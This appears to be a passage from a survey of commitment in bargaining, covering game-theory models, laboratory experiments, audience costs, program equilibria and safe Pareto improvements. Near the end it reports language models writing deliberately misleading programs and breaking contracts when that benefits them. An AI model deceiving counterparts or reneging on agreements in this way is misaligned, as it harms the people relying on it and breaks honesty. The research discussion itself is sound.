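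But if she would yield, an ordinary Bob can hold out deliberately to make her aware of the crazy type and get 80 himself. The proposal includes a proof that, in general, no policy can be both immune to such exploitation and optimal according to the agent's improved beliefs. It favours optimality, because an unexploitable agent must sometimes ignore a danger that it now recognises.

In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo objected that open-mindedness only restarts the race. Agents would compete to make threats that others had not thought of, knowing that an open-minded agent would revise its beliefs and give in. The authors replied that an agent which had known of the possibility from the start would also have wanted to yield, so open-mindedness leaves it no worse off than full awareness would have. Open-mindedness also removes one reason to stop thinking early. This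 is a good defence of open-mindedness as a way for a single agent to choose, but others still have an incentive to make threats, which was Kokotajlo's point.

### An imposed order

A trusted outsider may prevent a race to commit first by deciding who commits when. Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Sequential Commitment Games*, study a mediator who knows what moves the parties can make but not how much they value the outcomes. Before play starts, the mediator goes through the game's decision points in a fixed order. At each one, the party who will have to decide there may commit to a move or decline. Everyone sees the commitments as they are made, and the mediator enforces them.

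In one example, a coalition of two parties votes on two laws, each of which needs the support of both. Each party badly wants one law and mildly dislikes the other. If both laws pass, each party gets a payoff of 3, and if both fail, each gets 1. The party that votes first risks getting 0 if it supports the other's law and its own then fails, so it votes no, and both laws fail. But if the second party can commit beforehand to supporting the first party's law in return, both laws pass.

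Arieli and colleagues prove that, with two parties and no tied payoffs, a suitable order of questions always leads to an outcome to which no alternative is better for both. The mediator must ask about each decision only after asking about all the decisions that could follow it.

The following game shows why the order matters. Ann moves left or right, and then Bob chooses between two outcomes, with Ann's payoff first:

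| | Bob's first option | Bob's second option |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann moves left** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Ann moves right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the mediator asks Ann first. If she declines to commit, Bob can bind himself to his first option in both rows. She would then have to move left and accept 1. To prevent this, she commits to moving right, and each gets 2. Her defensive commitment locks out the outcome in which each would get 3.

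If the mediator asks Bob first, he makes that threat, and the result is 1 for Ann and 4 for him. No other outcome is better for both, as the theorem guarantees. But without any commitments Ann would have moved right and got 2. The procedure leaves her worse off, so she would have good reason to refuse to take part.

With four or more parties, no order of commitment works for all payoffs. In one example with four parties, everyone could have had 3 but ends up with 1. The party asked first gives up the outcome of 3 because, if it kept that outcome available, it could no longer make a threat that would stop another party from imposing a result in which the first party loses 3. Arieli and colleagues left the case of three parties open, but they found an order that works for any number of parties when each in turn can only end the game or pass the decision on.

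Simultaneous commitments offer no such guarantee, even for two parties, and neither does letting a party bind itself on all its decisions in one turn. The mediator must also prevent the parties from committing before the procedure starts, which may be the hardest condition to meet when they are already racing to commit.

### The power to commit not to commit

Dutta and Ishii study two parties who need no mediator because each can give up its own ability to commit. In each period, a party may rule out some of its actions at a small loss in payoff, permanently give up the ability to make further commitments, or wait. When neither wants to commit further, they play the game with the actions that remain.

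The stag hunt, a game in which cooperation pays best but is risky, shows how this helps:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 100, 100 | 20, 90 |
| **Ann plays safe** | 90, 20 | 80, 80 |

Two parties who do not trust each other may both play safe. But if Ann expected this outcome, she could commit to cooperating, and Bob would then cooperate too. So if she makes no commitment, Bob can infer that she already expects cooperation. Dutta and Ishii prove that mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium outcome when the parties do not randomise over their commitments. The parties can usually reach it without committing to anything.

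The option to renounce commitments matters more in larger games. Dutta and Ishii construct a game without this option, with four actions for each party, that has an equilibrium in which the parties get 4 and 3, although 10 and 13 are available. Both parties rule out the best outcome at the same time, because a party that didn't would end up with an even worse one. If a party can renounce commitments, it leaves the other as the only one able to commit, and the other will use that power to bring about the outcome both like best.

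This works because their interests coincide. In Chicken, if Bob renounces his power to commit, Ann can bind herself to demanding 80 and leave him with 20. Both would do better on average if they renounced commitments together and split the money evenly than if they risked a collision, but each would gain by committing after the other had renounced. They would need a way to make each renunciation conditional on the other.

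## Evidence from laboratory bargaining and from politics

Most of the models above assume that parties care only about their own share and take as much as a commitment allows. Experimenters can test this assumption by letting people make commitments in a bargaining game for real money. Political negotiations are harder to interpret because outsiders rarely know what each side would have accepted. But politicians must answer at home for breaking promises, which experimental subjects usually don't have to do.

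### Committing before an ultimatum

Several experiments build on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If both care only about money, the responder accepts any offer and the proposer takes nearly everything. In practice, proposers usually offer 40 to 50% of the money, and responders are very likely to refuse offers of 20% or less.

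The advantage should pass to a responder who can set a binding minimum and show it to the proposer before the offer. Chlass and Miettinen tested this with 288 students in Jena, Germany. Each pair had 12 euros to divide. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so an agreement was worth 10 euros more to the pair than an impasse. The students kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner in each. A third of them played each version of the game:

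| Version | What happens before the offer | Predicted payoffs (proposer, responder) |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | The responder sets a minimum that the proposer cannot see | 12, 0 |
| One-sided commitment | The responder sets a binding minimum, and the proposer sees it | 2, 10 |
| Two-sided commitment | Both set binding minimums simultaneously, then both see them | 2, 10 |

The last prediction takes an extra step because, as in the Nash demand game, many pairs of minimums that add up to exactly 12 are equilibria. A proposer gains nothing by committing, since she can wait, see what the responder has claimed and keep the rest. But if she commits to 6 and the responder commits to 7, she loses a deal that would have given her 5. A cautious proposer therefore does not commit, and a responder who expects this claims 10.

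Responders used their power but took much less than 10 euros, with commitments averaging about 6.4. This is practically an even split, because the estimate treats a commitment of 6 as lying anywhere between 6 and 6.99. An even split was also the most common choice. No responder committed to 10, whereas in the ultimatum game, where the proposer has almost the same power, seven proposers demanded 10 or more a total of 39 times. When both sides could commit, proposers did so even though it could not help them, and by the end nearly everyone in both roles was committing to 5 or 6.

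The following estimates, in euros, are for the end of the session. They come from regressions, so the payoffs in the last row add up to slightly more than 12.

| Version | Responder's minimum | Responder earns | Proposer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 4.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| One-sided commitment | 6.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Two-sided commitment | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Commitment raised the responder's earnings by more than 2 euros, while the proposer's earnings did not change significantly. The gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. In the ultimatum game, proposers had to guess the responder's hidden minimum, and some pairs were still failing to agree in the last rounds. When responders could commit, almost every pair agreed by then. Some pairs clashed in the early rounds, particularly with two-sided commitment, so subjects had to learn to avoid impasse.

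Chlass and Miettinen consider whether a dislike of unequal outcomes could explain the responders' restraint, but it does not explain why proposers in the ultimatum game asked for so much more than responders with similar power. Another possibility is that people make mistakes, though less often when mistakes would lose them more. This fits the one-sided game, because greedy commitments are more likely to provoke a refusal, but not the two-sided game, where a proposer who expects the responder to make mistakes has even more reason to wait.

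They favour two other explanations. One is reciprocity, in which people are generous to those who leave them good options and spiteful to those who take such options away. A responder who commits to 6 rules out a greedy offer but still leaves the proposer half. The other is a concern for equal opportunity. In the ultimatum game, the proposer can choose among many divisions while the responder can only accept or refuse, and people with fewer choices may want compensation. If both have committed to 6, each can only accept or refuse the even split. In a questionnaire after the game, subjects who appealed to equal rights in their moral reasoning tended to be those who had behaved as the equal-opportunity theory predicts. But this is only a correlation, and both theories predict moderate commitments here, so the experiment does not show which is right.

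The design also excludes the gamble that produces impasse in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, because every commitment held and nobody could hope that the other side's would fail. Commitments cost nothing, and the proposer always saw the responder's before making an offer. Even in theory, two parties with perfectly reliable commitments can settle on an even split. The results therefore count against the prediction that the only party to commit takes everything, but they provide little evidence about how often uncertain commitments conflict.

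### Choosing how firmly to commit

In the experiment reported in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders also chose how firmly to bind themselves. Each set a minimum acceptable offer and a cost of accepting less. For example, a responder who sets a minimum of 50 units and a cost of 20 still gains by accepting an offer of 30. If the cost is 50, the responder would lose by accepting any offer below the minimum, so the commitment is fully credible.

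Fewer than 40% of responders chose a cost high enough to make their commitment fully credible, although proposers were more likely to give way to those who did. Women and people who disliked inequality were more likely to choose weaker commitments. To test whether responders did this to leave more room for a deal, Chen and colleagues told some of them the smallest share that their proposer would accept. The results suggested that this was not the reason.

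Chlass and Miettinen report that responders also did not adjust their commitments to what they learned about the proposer's. In their own experiment, subjects reacted only slightly to the other side's power to commit, with responders asking for about 0.34 euros less when proposers could commit too. If people ignore the other side's commitment when making their own, committing first brings little advantage, and two commitments can conflict even when one party could see the other's before making its own.

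A commitment can also prevent agreement because the party making it does not know the other side's costs. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested a model in which two parties negotiate over a public good and each knows only its own costs. The model predicts that agreement is less likely if one side commits beforehand. In the laboratory, this effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for subjects who did not simply maximise their earnings.

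### Refusing to look and sending a delegate

A party may also commit by refusing to find out what the other side has demanded. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) studied this with 254 participants in Copenhagen. It was a forerunner of *Do people make strategic commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010). The first mover, here called Ann, demands part of 100 points, and then Bob makes his demand. If the demands are incompatible, both get nothing. Bob decides beforehand whether he will see Ann's demand. Ann learns of his decision in one version of the game but not in another.

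If Ann knows that Bob will look, she can demand nearly everything and leave him to accept the rest. If she knows that he won't, they are in effect making simultaneous demands, and half is the obvious choice. The averages over 15 rounds were:

| | Ann demands | Bob demands | Ann earns | Bob earns | Points paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann knows Bob will look** | 63 | 43 | 46 | 31 | 77% |
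| **Ann knows Bob won't look** | 50 | 50 | 46 | 46 | 92% |
| **Ann doesn't know, and Bob looks** | 60 | 44 | 47 | 34 | 80% |
| **Ann doesn't know, and Bob doesn't look** | 60 | 49 | 24 | 21 | 45% |

When Ann knew of Bob's refusal to look, he earned about 15 points more and she lost nothing on average, because fewer deals failed. She rarely seemed to resent his refusal, and demanded more than half in only 5 of 382 such cases. When she did not know of it, she kept demanding about 60 while he demanded about half, and they wasted more than half the points. This second case is the closest these experiments come to the collisions in the section on timing, where each party acts without knowing what the other has done.

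Subjects took time to see the advantage of not looking. When the first mover could observe whether the second mover looked, over 60% of second movers looked in the early rounds, but fewer than 15% did near the end. Poulsen suggests that people start with a habit of treating information as useful and have to unlearn it. Only one side could refuse to look, so the experiment does not show whether the two sides would split evenly or clash if both refused.

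Schelling's narrow mandate also has a laboratory version. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, let a player in the ultimatum game hire a delegate and set a pay scale based on how much money the delegate brought back. A responder could therefore pay the delegate only for bringing back the largest possible share. If the proposer saw this contract, the delegate's refusal of anything less would be credible.

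Poulsen reports that responders got 48.8% of the money with a delegate and 39.2% without one. The delegate reduced the proposers' share from 49.2% to 39.4%. In both cases about 12% went to neither side, so the delegate shifted money from proposers to responders without increasing the amount lost. No responder wrote the extreme contract that is optimal in theory. When proposers could not see the contract, the responders' share fell, because proposers expected the delegate to accept tougher terms.

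Proposers also gained from using delegates, even though a proposer who can already make a final offer does not need a commitment. Responders were probably more reluctant to refuse a low offer because refusing would also leave the delegate unpaid. Some of a delegate's value may therefore come from the other side's sympathy.

### Pretending to be stubborn

When Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested Abreu and Gul's model of reputation in bargaining, some subjects imitated the stubborn players in the experiment. Others opened with a modest demand that was compatible with the stubborn players' demand. But subjects made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the theory predicts.

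Malik, Mihm and colleagues used a similar design in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*. When bargainers did not know each other's gender, men were more likely than women to imitate the stubborn players, but this difference disappeared when they knew. Pairs of men took longer to agree than other pairs.

People do commit themselves into impasse, but how often depends heavily on what they can see. Experienced subjects nearly always avoided impasse when commitments were visible and the sum divided evenly. They reached it much more often when one side's commitment was hidden, or when a bargainer could not tell stubbornness from pretence. None of these experiments tested the case in which Ellingsen and Miettinen predict that both sides will claim everything, where commitments might fail and both sides have equal reasons to attempt them. The concern for fairness that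 restrained subjects in Jena might still moderate such claims, but it would help less in a dispute where the two sides disagree about what is fair, or where each bargainer has supporters who reward toughness.

### Audience costs and public pledges

An audience cost is the political loss that leaders suffer at home when they back down from a public threat or promise. Fearon made the idea central to the study of international crises in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two states confront each other in public, and at any moment each can attack, back down or let the crisis continue. The longer it continues, the more a leader loses by backing down.

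For example, suppose that each leader would lose 20 units of political support by going to war, and that the support lost by backing down starts at zero and rises by 2 units a week. In the first week, both leaders would rather retreat than fight. After ten weeks, either would lose more support by retreating than by fighting, so neither backs down and they go to war. This is incentive lock-out, in which both leaders can still order a retreat but no longer want to.

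Audience costs can also prevent wars. A leader who is bluffing has more reason to avoid a public confrontation, so letting these costs build up is evidence of resolve, and the other side may concede before both are locked in. Fearon concluded that the state whose leader faces the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and suggested that this gives democracies an advantage.

*Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2005) examines public pledges made before talks begin. A leader who would suffer politically at home for breaking a pledge can use it to get better terms. But when both leaders would suffer similarly, both make high public demands that no agreement can satisfy, and both would do better if neither could make such demands.

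An example with invented numbers shows why. Without pledges, Ann and Bob's governments split 100 units evenly. If only one leader pledges to get 60, the other gives way and takes 40. If both pledge to get 60, they still split the units evenly, but each loses 8 units of support for breaking the pledge.

| | Bob pledges | Bob stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann pledges** | 42, 42 | 60, 40 |
| **Ann stays silent** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

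Each leader does better by pledging, whatever the other does, so both pledge and end up with 42 instead of 50. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma without an impasse. The parties reach the same deal they would have reached without pledges, but they are worse off because they promised more than it delivers. In Muthoo's model, by contrast, parties who know each other's costs choose compatible demands, so no one has to back down.

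Leventoğlu and Tarar see the dilemma as a reason for secret negotiations. This fits Schelling's remark that parties who fear stalemate may agree to talk in private. But in the example, a leader who expects the other to stay silent gains 10 units by going public. Secrecy therefore needs further support, such as a shared expectation that a leak will end the talks.

Researchers dispute how large audience costs are in practice. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) reports survey experiments in which Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who stayed out of the dispute. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) finds little sign that such costs drove events in historical crises. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to allow a retreat, and the public cared more about the policy than about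 the leader's consistency.

### The American government shutdown of 2018–19

A US budget dispute shows how hard it is to identify these effects in real negotiations. On 11 December 2018, with funding for part of the federal government about to run out, President Donald Trump met the Democratic leaders Nancy Pelosi and Chuck Schumer in front of television cameras. He wanted $5 billion for a wall on the Mexican border and said he would be "proud to shut down the government for border security". The Democrats were willing to keep funding for border barriers at its existing level of about $1.3 billion.

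On 19 December the Senate passed by voice vote a temporary budget without money for the wall, and Republican leaders expected the president to sign it. Conservative commentators and members of Congress attacked the bill, and he refused to sign it the next day. The shutdown began on 22 December. Pelosi, who became Speaker of the House on 3 January, told reporters, "We're not doing a wall." By then the president was asking for $5.7 billion.

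The shutdown lasted 35 days, longer than any before it, and about 800,000 federal employees went without pay until it ended. On 25 January the president signed a temporary budget with no money for the wall. The final budget, in February, provided $1.375 billion for barriers, close to what the Democrats had been offering in December. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the shutdown had reduced economic output by $11 billion, of which $3 billion would never be recovered.

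The two sides therefore took incompatible public positions, the delay was costly, and the final terms were close to the earlier offer. There is also unusually good evidence that a temporary agreement was within reach, since the Senate had already passed one. The claim that the pledges caused the delay is an inference from the model. Audience costs would explain why the president reversed himself after his supporters criticized him, but he may also have believed that a shutdown would get him the wall. Many Democrats opposed the wall on its merits and might have refused to fund it even if they had made no public pledge.

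It is also unclear whether both leaders ended up worse off, as they do in Leventoğlu and Tarar's model. Pelosi gave up very little. The president declared a national emergency on the day he signed the final budget and used the declaration to redirect billions of dollars more to the wall, which he could have done before the shutdown. Much of the loss fell on federal employees, contractors and others in the wider economy who took no part in the talks. Leaders, unlike the subjects in Jena, do not bear all the losses from an impasse, which may help explain why they make pledges that are wasteful overall.

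The public positions also lacked an obvious midpoint, because one side had promised a wall and the other had promised no wall. The February budget avoided this problem by funding only barrier designs already in use, so Democrats could call the result fencing and the president could call it a wall. Schelling recommended this kind of reinterpretation for parties who have staked their reputations.

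## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

Even if two leaders would both do better without public pledges, neither can solve the problem by giving them up unilaterally. In the earlier example, each gets 50 if both stay silent and 42 if both pledge. But if only Ann binds herself to silence, Bob pledges and gets 60, leaving her 40. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that an unconditional commitment is not enough to overcome any Prisoner's Dilemma, but a conditional one is.

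Under a conditional commitment, what a party must do depends on what the other parties do or have committed to. Ann could adopt the rule "I stay silent if you are bound to this same rule, and otherwise I pledge". If Bob adopts it too, both stay silent and get 50. If he adopts any other rule, Ann pledges and he gets at most 42, so he has no reason to switch, and neither does Ann.

### Programs that read each other

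Tennenholtz (2004) formalized this idea in *Program Equilibrium*. In a program game, each party submits a computer program that receives the other's program as input and then chooses an action for its owner. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no party would do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both parties submit this program, they cooperate in equilibrium, even if they meet only once.

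Ann's rule refers to Bob's rule and not to his action because rules about actions can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. If both parties in a Prisoner's Dilemma promise to match the other's action, their promises don't determine whether they both cooperate or both defect. A rule that responds to the text of the other rule always determines an action.

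Such rules do not require computers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorcing couple who can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, so hiring one is a conditional commitment.

Comparing texts is fragile, however, since two programs that behave identically may differ by a single character. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) therefore studies programs that simulate each other. Such programs may end up simulating each other without end. One solution is for a program to cooperate without running the simulation in a small fraction of cases, so that the chain eventually stops. Analysing unfamiliar code is also hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three finishers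 ignored it and played randomly. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the practical problem that some parties may be unwilling to reveal their programs.

### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues show that for any game with two parties and a finite number of actions, there is a set of conditional commitments whose equilibria produce every possible combination of payoffs that is individually rational for both. A payoff is individually rational for Ann if it is at least as much as she could get when Bob tries to keep her payoff as low as possible. The possible payoffs include averages from lotteries over outcomes. The commitments are voluntary, so either party can decline to make one and play the original game.

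In the proof, each party's commitment specifies a target (which may be a lottery over outcomes), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both name the same target, the two numbers determine the result of the lottery. Suppose the target is a fair coin toss between 80/20 and 20/80, Ann's number is 0.7, and Bob's is 0.5. The numbers add up to 1.2, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.2, which selects 80/20 because it is below 0.5. As long as Ann picks her number at random, both results are equally likely whatever Bob picks, so he cannot rig the lottery.

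If the targets differ, both parties take their fallback actions, which each has chosen to limit the other's payoff. A party that departs from the expected target therefore gets no more than its individually rational minimum. The target gives it at least that much, so it has no reason to depart.

In the pledge example, each leader can secure 42 by pledging. By the theorem, every division from 58/42 to 42/58 is therefore an equilibrium, with lotteries where necessary. Conditional commitments let the leaders escape the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they still have to agree on one of these divisions.

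When Ann and Bob divide 100 units by naming demands, neither can guarantee themselves anything, because the other can always demand all 100. Every split is an equilibrium of the program game, as it was without programs, and so are wasteful outcomes. For example, both programs could choose a lottery that gives an even split 20% of the time and an impasse otherwise, which is worth 10 units to each party. Neither could do better by switching programs, because the other's program would then demand all 100.

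### Two programs that insist on different splits

Suppose Ann's program names the split 60/40. It demands 60 if Bob's program names the same split, and 100 if it does not. Bob can submit a matching program and get 40, but he can also submit one that names 40/60 and treats hers in the same way. Their payoffs are:

| | Bob names 60/40 | Bob names 40/60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann names 60/40** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |
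| **Ann names 40/60** | 0, 0 | 40, 60 |

Both agreements are equilibria. If each party submits the program for the agreement it prefers, both get nothing, even though each program reads the other perfectly and would be part of an equilibrium with a different partner. Having both programs demand 60 instead of 100 after a mismatch would not help, because the demands would still add up to 120. In the randomised equilibrium, each party names its preferred split 60% of the time. They fail to agree in 52% of cases, and each gets 24 on average.

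Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria "require a high degree of coordination". They compare the parties to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two are fairly likely to choose the same contract if they can talk first. But when the contracts differ in price, that conversation is a negotiation, and Ann may use it to announce that she will sign only the 60/40 contract.

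DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) observe in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that most research on program games has studied their equilibria, not the failure to coordinate on one. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton add in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that transparency could make this problem worse, because an aggressive commitment becomes more attractive when the other side can verify it.

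### Why withdrawing a conflicting demand is not an easy repair

A natural fix is a program that withdraws its demand if it conflicts with the other side's. Suppose such a yielding program splits the units evenly with another yielding program but accepts 40 from a hard program, which always demands 60. An impasse then occurs only if both parties submit hard programs.

The choice of programs is now a game of Chicken, because each side does better with a hard program if the other submits a yielding one. Bob does better with a hard program if he thinks Ann is more than 80% likely to submit a yielding one. If Ann is equally confident about Bob, both submit hard programs and get nothing.

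The temptation to submit a hard program grows with the other side's willingness to yield. If yielding programs accept as little as 10, a hard program can demand 90, and it is the better choice whenever the probability of facing a yielding program is above 20%. So a promise to withdraw any conflicting demand encourages the other side to demand much more.

DiGiovanni and colleagues describe the same failure between two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Their principals prefer different time slots, and each expects the other's assistant to give way to one that always insists on its principal's slot. Both therefore send assistants that insist, and the meeting does not take place.

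Ann could reduce the temptation by yielding only some of the time. If her program accepts 40 only 80% of the time, Bob's hard program earns him 48 on average, less than the 50 he could get by yielding. But if Bob insists anyway, perhaps because he considers 60 his fair share, they reach an impasse one time in five. The next section describes DiGiovanni and colleagues' proposal for programs that renegotiate after a clash.

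### Commitments to a range of actions

Economists have also studied parties who can bind themselves but cannot make their commitments depend on each other's. In *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006), two parties simultaneously make perfectly binding commitments to rule out some of their own actions before they play a game. Each action is a number, such as a tax rate, and each party must keep an unbroken range of numbers. Each party's payoff changes smoothly with both actions and has a single peak as its own action varies. Neither party randomises.

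Under these assumptions, the outcome is inefficient in all but exceptional cases, meaning that another outcome would be better for both sides. An invented example based on tax competition, one of their applications, shows why. Two countries, Ann's and Bob's, tax capital that can move between them. If Ann's country sets a rate of *a*% and Bob's sets *b*%, hers raises *a*(12 − 2*a* + *b*) and his raises *b*(12 − 2*b* + *a*). Without commitments, both choose 4% and each raises 32. If both chose 6%, each would raise 36.

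Suppose both promise never to go below 6%. With Bob stuck at 6%, Ann would do better to make no promise and charge 4.5%, which raises 40.5. Bob has the same incentive, so the two promises are not an equilibrium. The best the countries can do is for one to fix its rate at about 4.3% and the other to respond freely with about 4.1%. They then raise 32.1 and 33.2, a small improvement for both.

The general proof uses a similar deviation. If neither party's action is its best reply to the other's, each must be at the edge of the range it has kept. Bob can then gain by committing to an action slightly closer to his best reply, because Ann's action will not change. So in equilibrium, at least one party must be playing its best reply. A small change in that party's action would lower its own payoff by almost nothing but would usually help the other, who could offer a smaller concession in return.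 Both would gain, but they have no way to make this exchange through their commitments.

Schelling suggested that parties who don't trust each other might proceed in small steps. But Bade and colleagues find that in their model, the parties can reach exactly the same outcomes with several rounds of commitment as with one. The countries can't make their commitments conditional on each other's. If each could promise "at least 6% if you are bound to this same rule, and otherwise 4%", neither would gain by leaving the arrangement.

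### Promises of side payments

Parties might also try to pay each other to cooperate. As *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports, Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that side payments do not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each party commits to them unilaterally. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, the parties know each other's payoffs and can transfer them freely. They simultaneously announce binding payments that depend on the actions taken, then play the game.

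Suppose the two leaders can transfer units in this way, and each promises the other 11 for staying silent. Both are then better off staying silent, the payments cancel out, and each gets 50. But Ann can do better by changing her promise. She first promises to return whatever Bob pays her, which cancels his offer. She then offers him 3 if he stays silent while she pledges. Bob gets 43 by staying silent and 42 by pledging, so he stays silent and Ann gets 57.

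Ann can secure 57 units in this way whatever Bob has promised, and Bob can do the same whatever Ann has promised. There are only 100 units, so no fixed pair of promises is stable, because at least one of them always gets less than 57 and wants to change their promise.

Side payments can undermine an efficient outcome that was stable without them. When Ann and Bob name demands for the 100 units, 50 and 50 is an equilibrium. If they can promise payments, Ann can commit to paying Bob 100 units if she demands anything other than 99. She will then demand 99, leaving Bob at most 1. This works like Schelling's bet, except that the forfeit goes to the other bargainer. Bob could make the same promise, and if both do so at once, their demands will add up to more than 100 units.

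Later work has changed how such promises take effect. One approach is a contract that binds nobody until both parties accept it. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), the parties instead commit to payments in small steps. After every step, there is still an equilibrium that punishes whoever departs from the plan, and the steps continue until the intended outcome is an equilibrium. Small steps work here, though they failed for Bade and colleagues, because the parties change payoffs rather than only rule out actions. Both approaches still require the parties to have the same agreement in mind.

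Xiong (2018) proves in *Commitment Design*, a preliminary draft, that a suitable procedure for making commitments can always achieve a Pareto-efficient outcome. Like the mediator who decides the order of commitments, an outside designer would have to impose the procedure before the parties bound themselves in other ways.

### Language models as authors and readers of commitments

Language models can now write programs for such games and interpret those of others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that the best model they tested could predict with up to 88% accuracy whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative opponent. They also had a model write programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and for a game of collecting coins on a grid. Between rounds, the model could read its opponent's last program and write a new one of its own.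 It wrote cooperative, exploitative and deliberately misleading programs. The programs examined each other's code most in the first round and relied more on the record of play afterwards. Neither game requires the players to agree on how to divide a fixed sum, so the experiments do not test whether programs would insist on different splits.

Glass comes closer to that problem with strategies written in ordinary language. One player either shares a sum equally or takes all of it, depending on how a language model interprets that player's strategy in light of the other's. The players then swap roles. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best overall. But two of them, both meant to protect cooperation, punish each other. "Cooperation coalition" takes from anyone who shares with exploiters, including players who share with everybody. "Chivalry" takes from anyone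 who would exploit players who share with everybody. Both therefore do worse than if they had shared. Kokotajlo's two AI systems with different definitions of bullying fail in much the same way.

Other experiments let models negotiate contracts instead of reading each other's programs. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had models trade coloured chips to cross a board. On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. Without contracts, no model found an outcome on these boards that was better for both players than not interacting. Contracts enforced by code raised the joint score across all boards from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the unequal boards, they mainly helped the weaker player, whose score rose by 68%. The stronger player's score did not change significantly.

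The models had more trouble finding terms that benefited both sides than reaching agreement, since they accepted a contract 86% of the time. Each model played against a copy of itself, which may have made agreement easier. All six models date from 2025, so current ones may negotiate better. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models likewise reached less valuable contracts than a simple rule for making concessions would have produced. They also broke their contracts when doing so benefited them. Enforcing the contracts with code could prevent this.

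Tewolde and colleagues obtained better results with a procedure for choosing the contract. They tested six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models achieved about 7% of the possible gain from cooperating without any mechanism, and about 80% with contracts that set payments between the players. Every player proposed a contract, all of them voted on the proposals, and a random draw broke ties. This settled which contract was on offer, so the players did not face Ann and Bob's problem, where one program specifies 60/40 and the other 40/60.

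## Agreements that reduce the cost of conflict without settling the split

Ann and Bob's programs earn nothing when one names 60/40 and the other names 40/60, because each insists on its own split. Ann and Bob may still be able to agree on what happens when their demands clash. Suppose they both claim a territory worth 100 and will fight over it if talks fail. Ann would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 30 by fighting, so war is worth 30 to her and 10 to Bob on average. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that parties in this position could replace the war with a lottery. If the lottery gives Ann a 60% chance of getting the territory, it is worth 60 to her and 40 to Bob, so each gets 30 more than from war.

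Ann and Bob are both sure to benefit from replacing war with a lottery only if they bargain as they would have under the threat of war. If Bob asks for more because failing to agree is now less harmful, Ann may end up worse off. They therefore commit to making the same demands as before and to holding the lottery only if those demands clash. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a similar arrangement, simulated conflict, in which the parties honour the outcome of a simulated war. It mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

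Such an arrangement is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. An agent's original strategy is the way it would bargain without the change. If *p* stands for the parties' original strategies, *f*(*p*) for the changed ones and *U*ᵢ for party *i*'s payoff, then *f* is an SPI when

*U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*)

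for every party *i* and every *p* in the set of strategies under consideration. To know whether an even split would be a Pareto improvement, Ann and Bob have to predict how they would otherwise have fared. If Ann expects to get 80, she will refuse it. An SPI requires no such prediction, because it helps or does no harm in every case.

### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the concept with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, whose judgement it trusts but cannot predict. A commission can demand the desert or yield it, and it can raise an army or not. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

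| | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Yield, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army, whatever the other does, so both commissions raise one. They then play the game of Chicken in the top-left corner, where war follows if both make demands.

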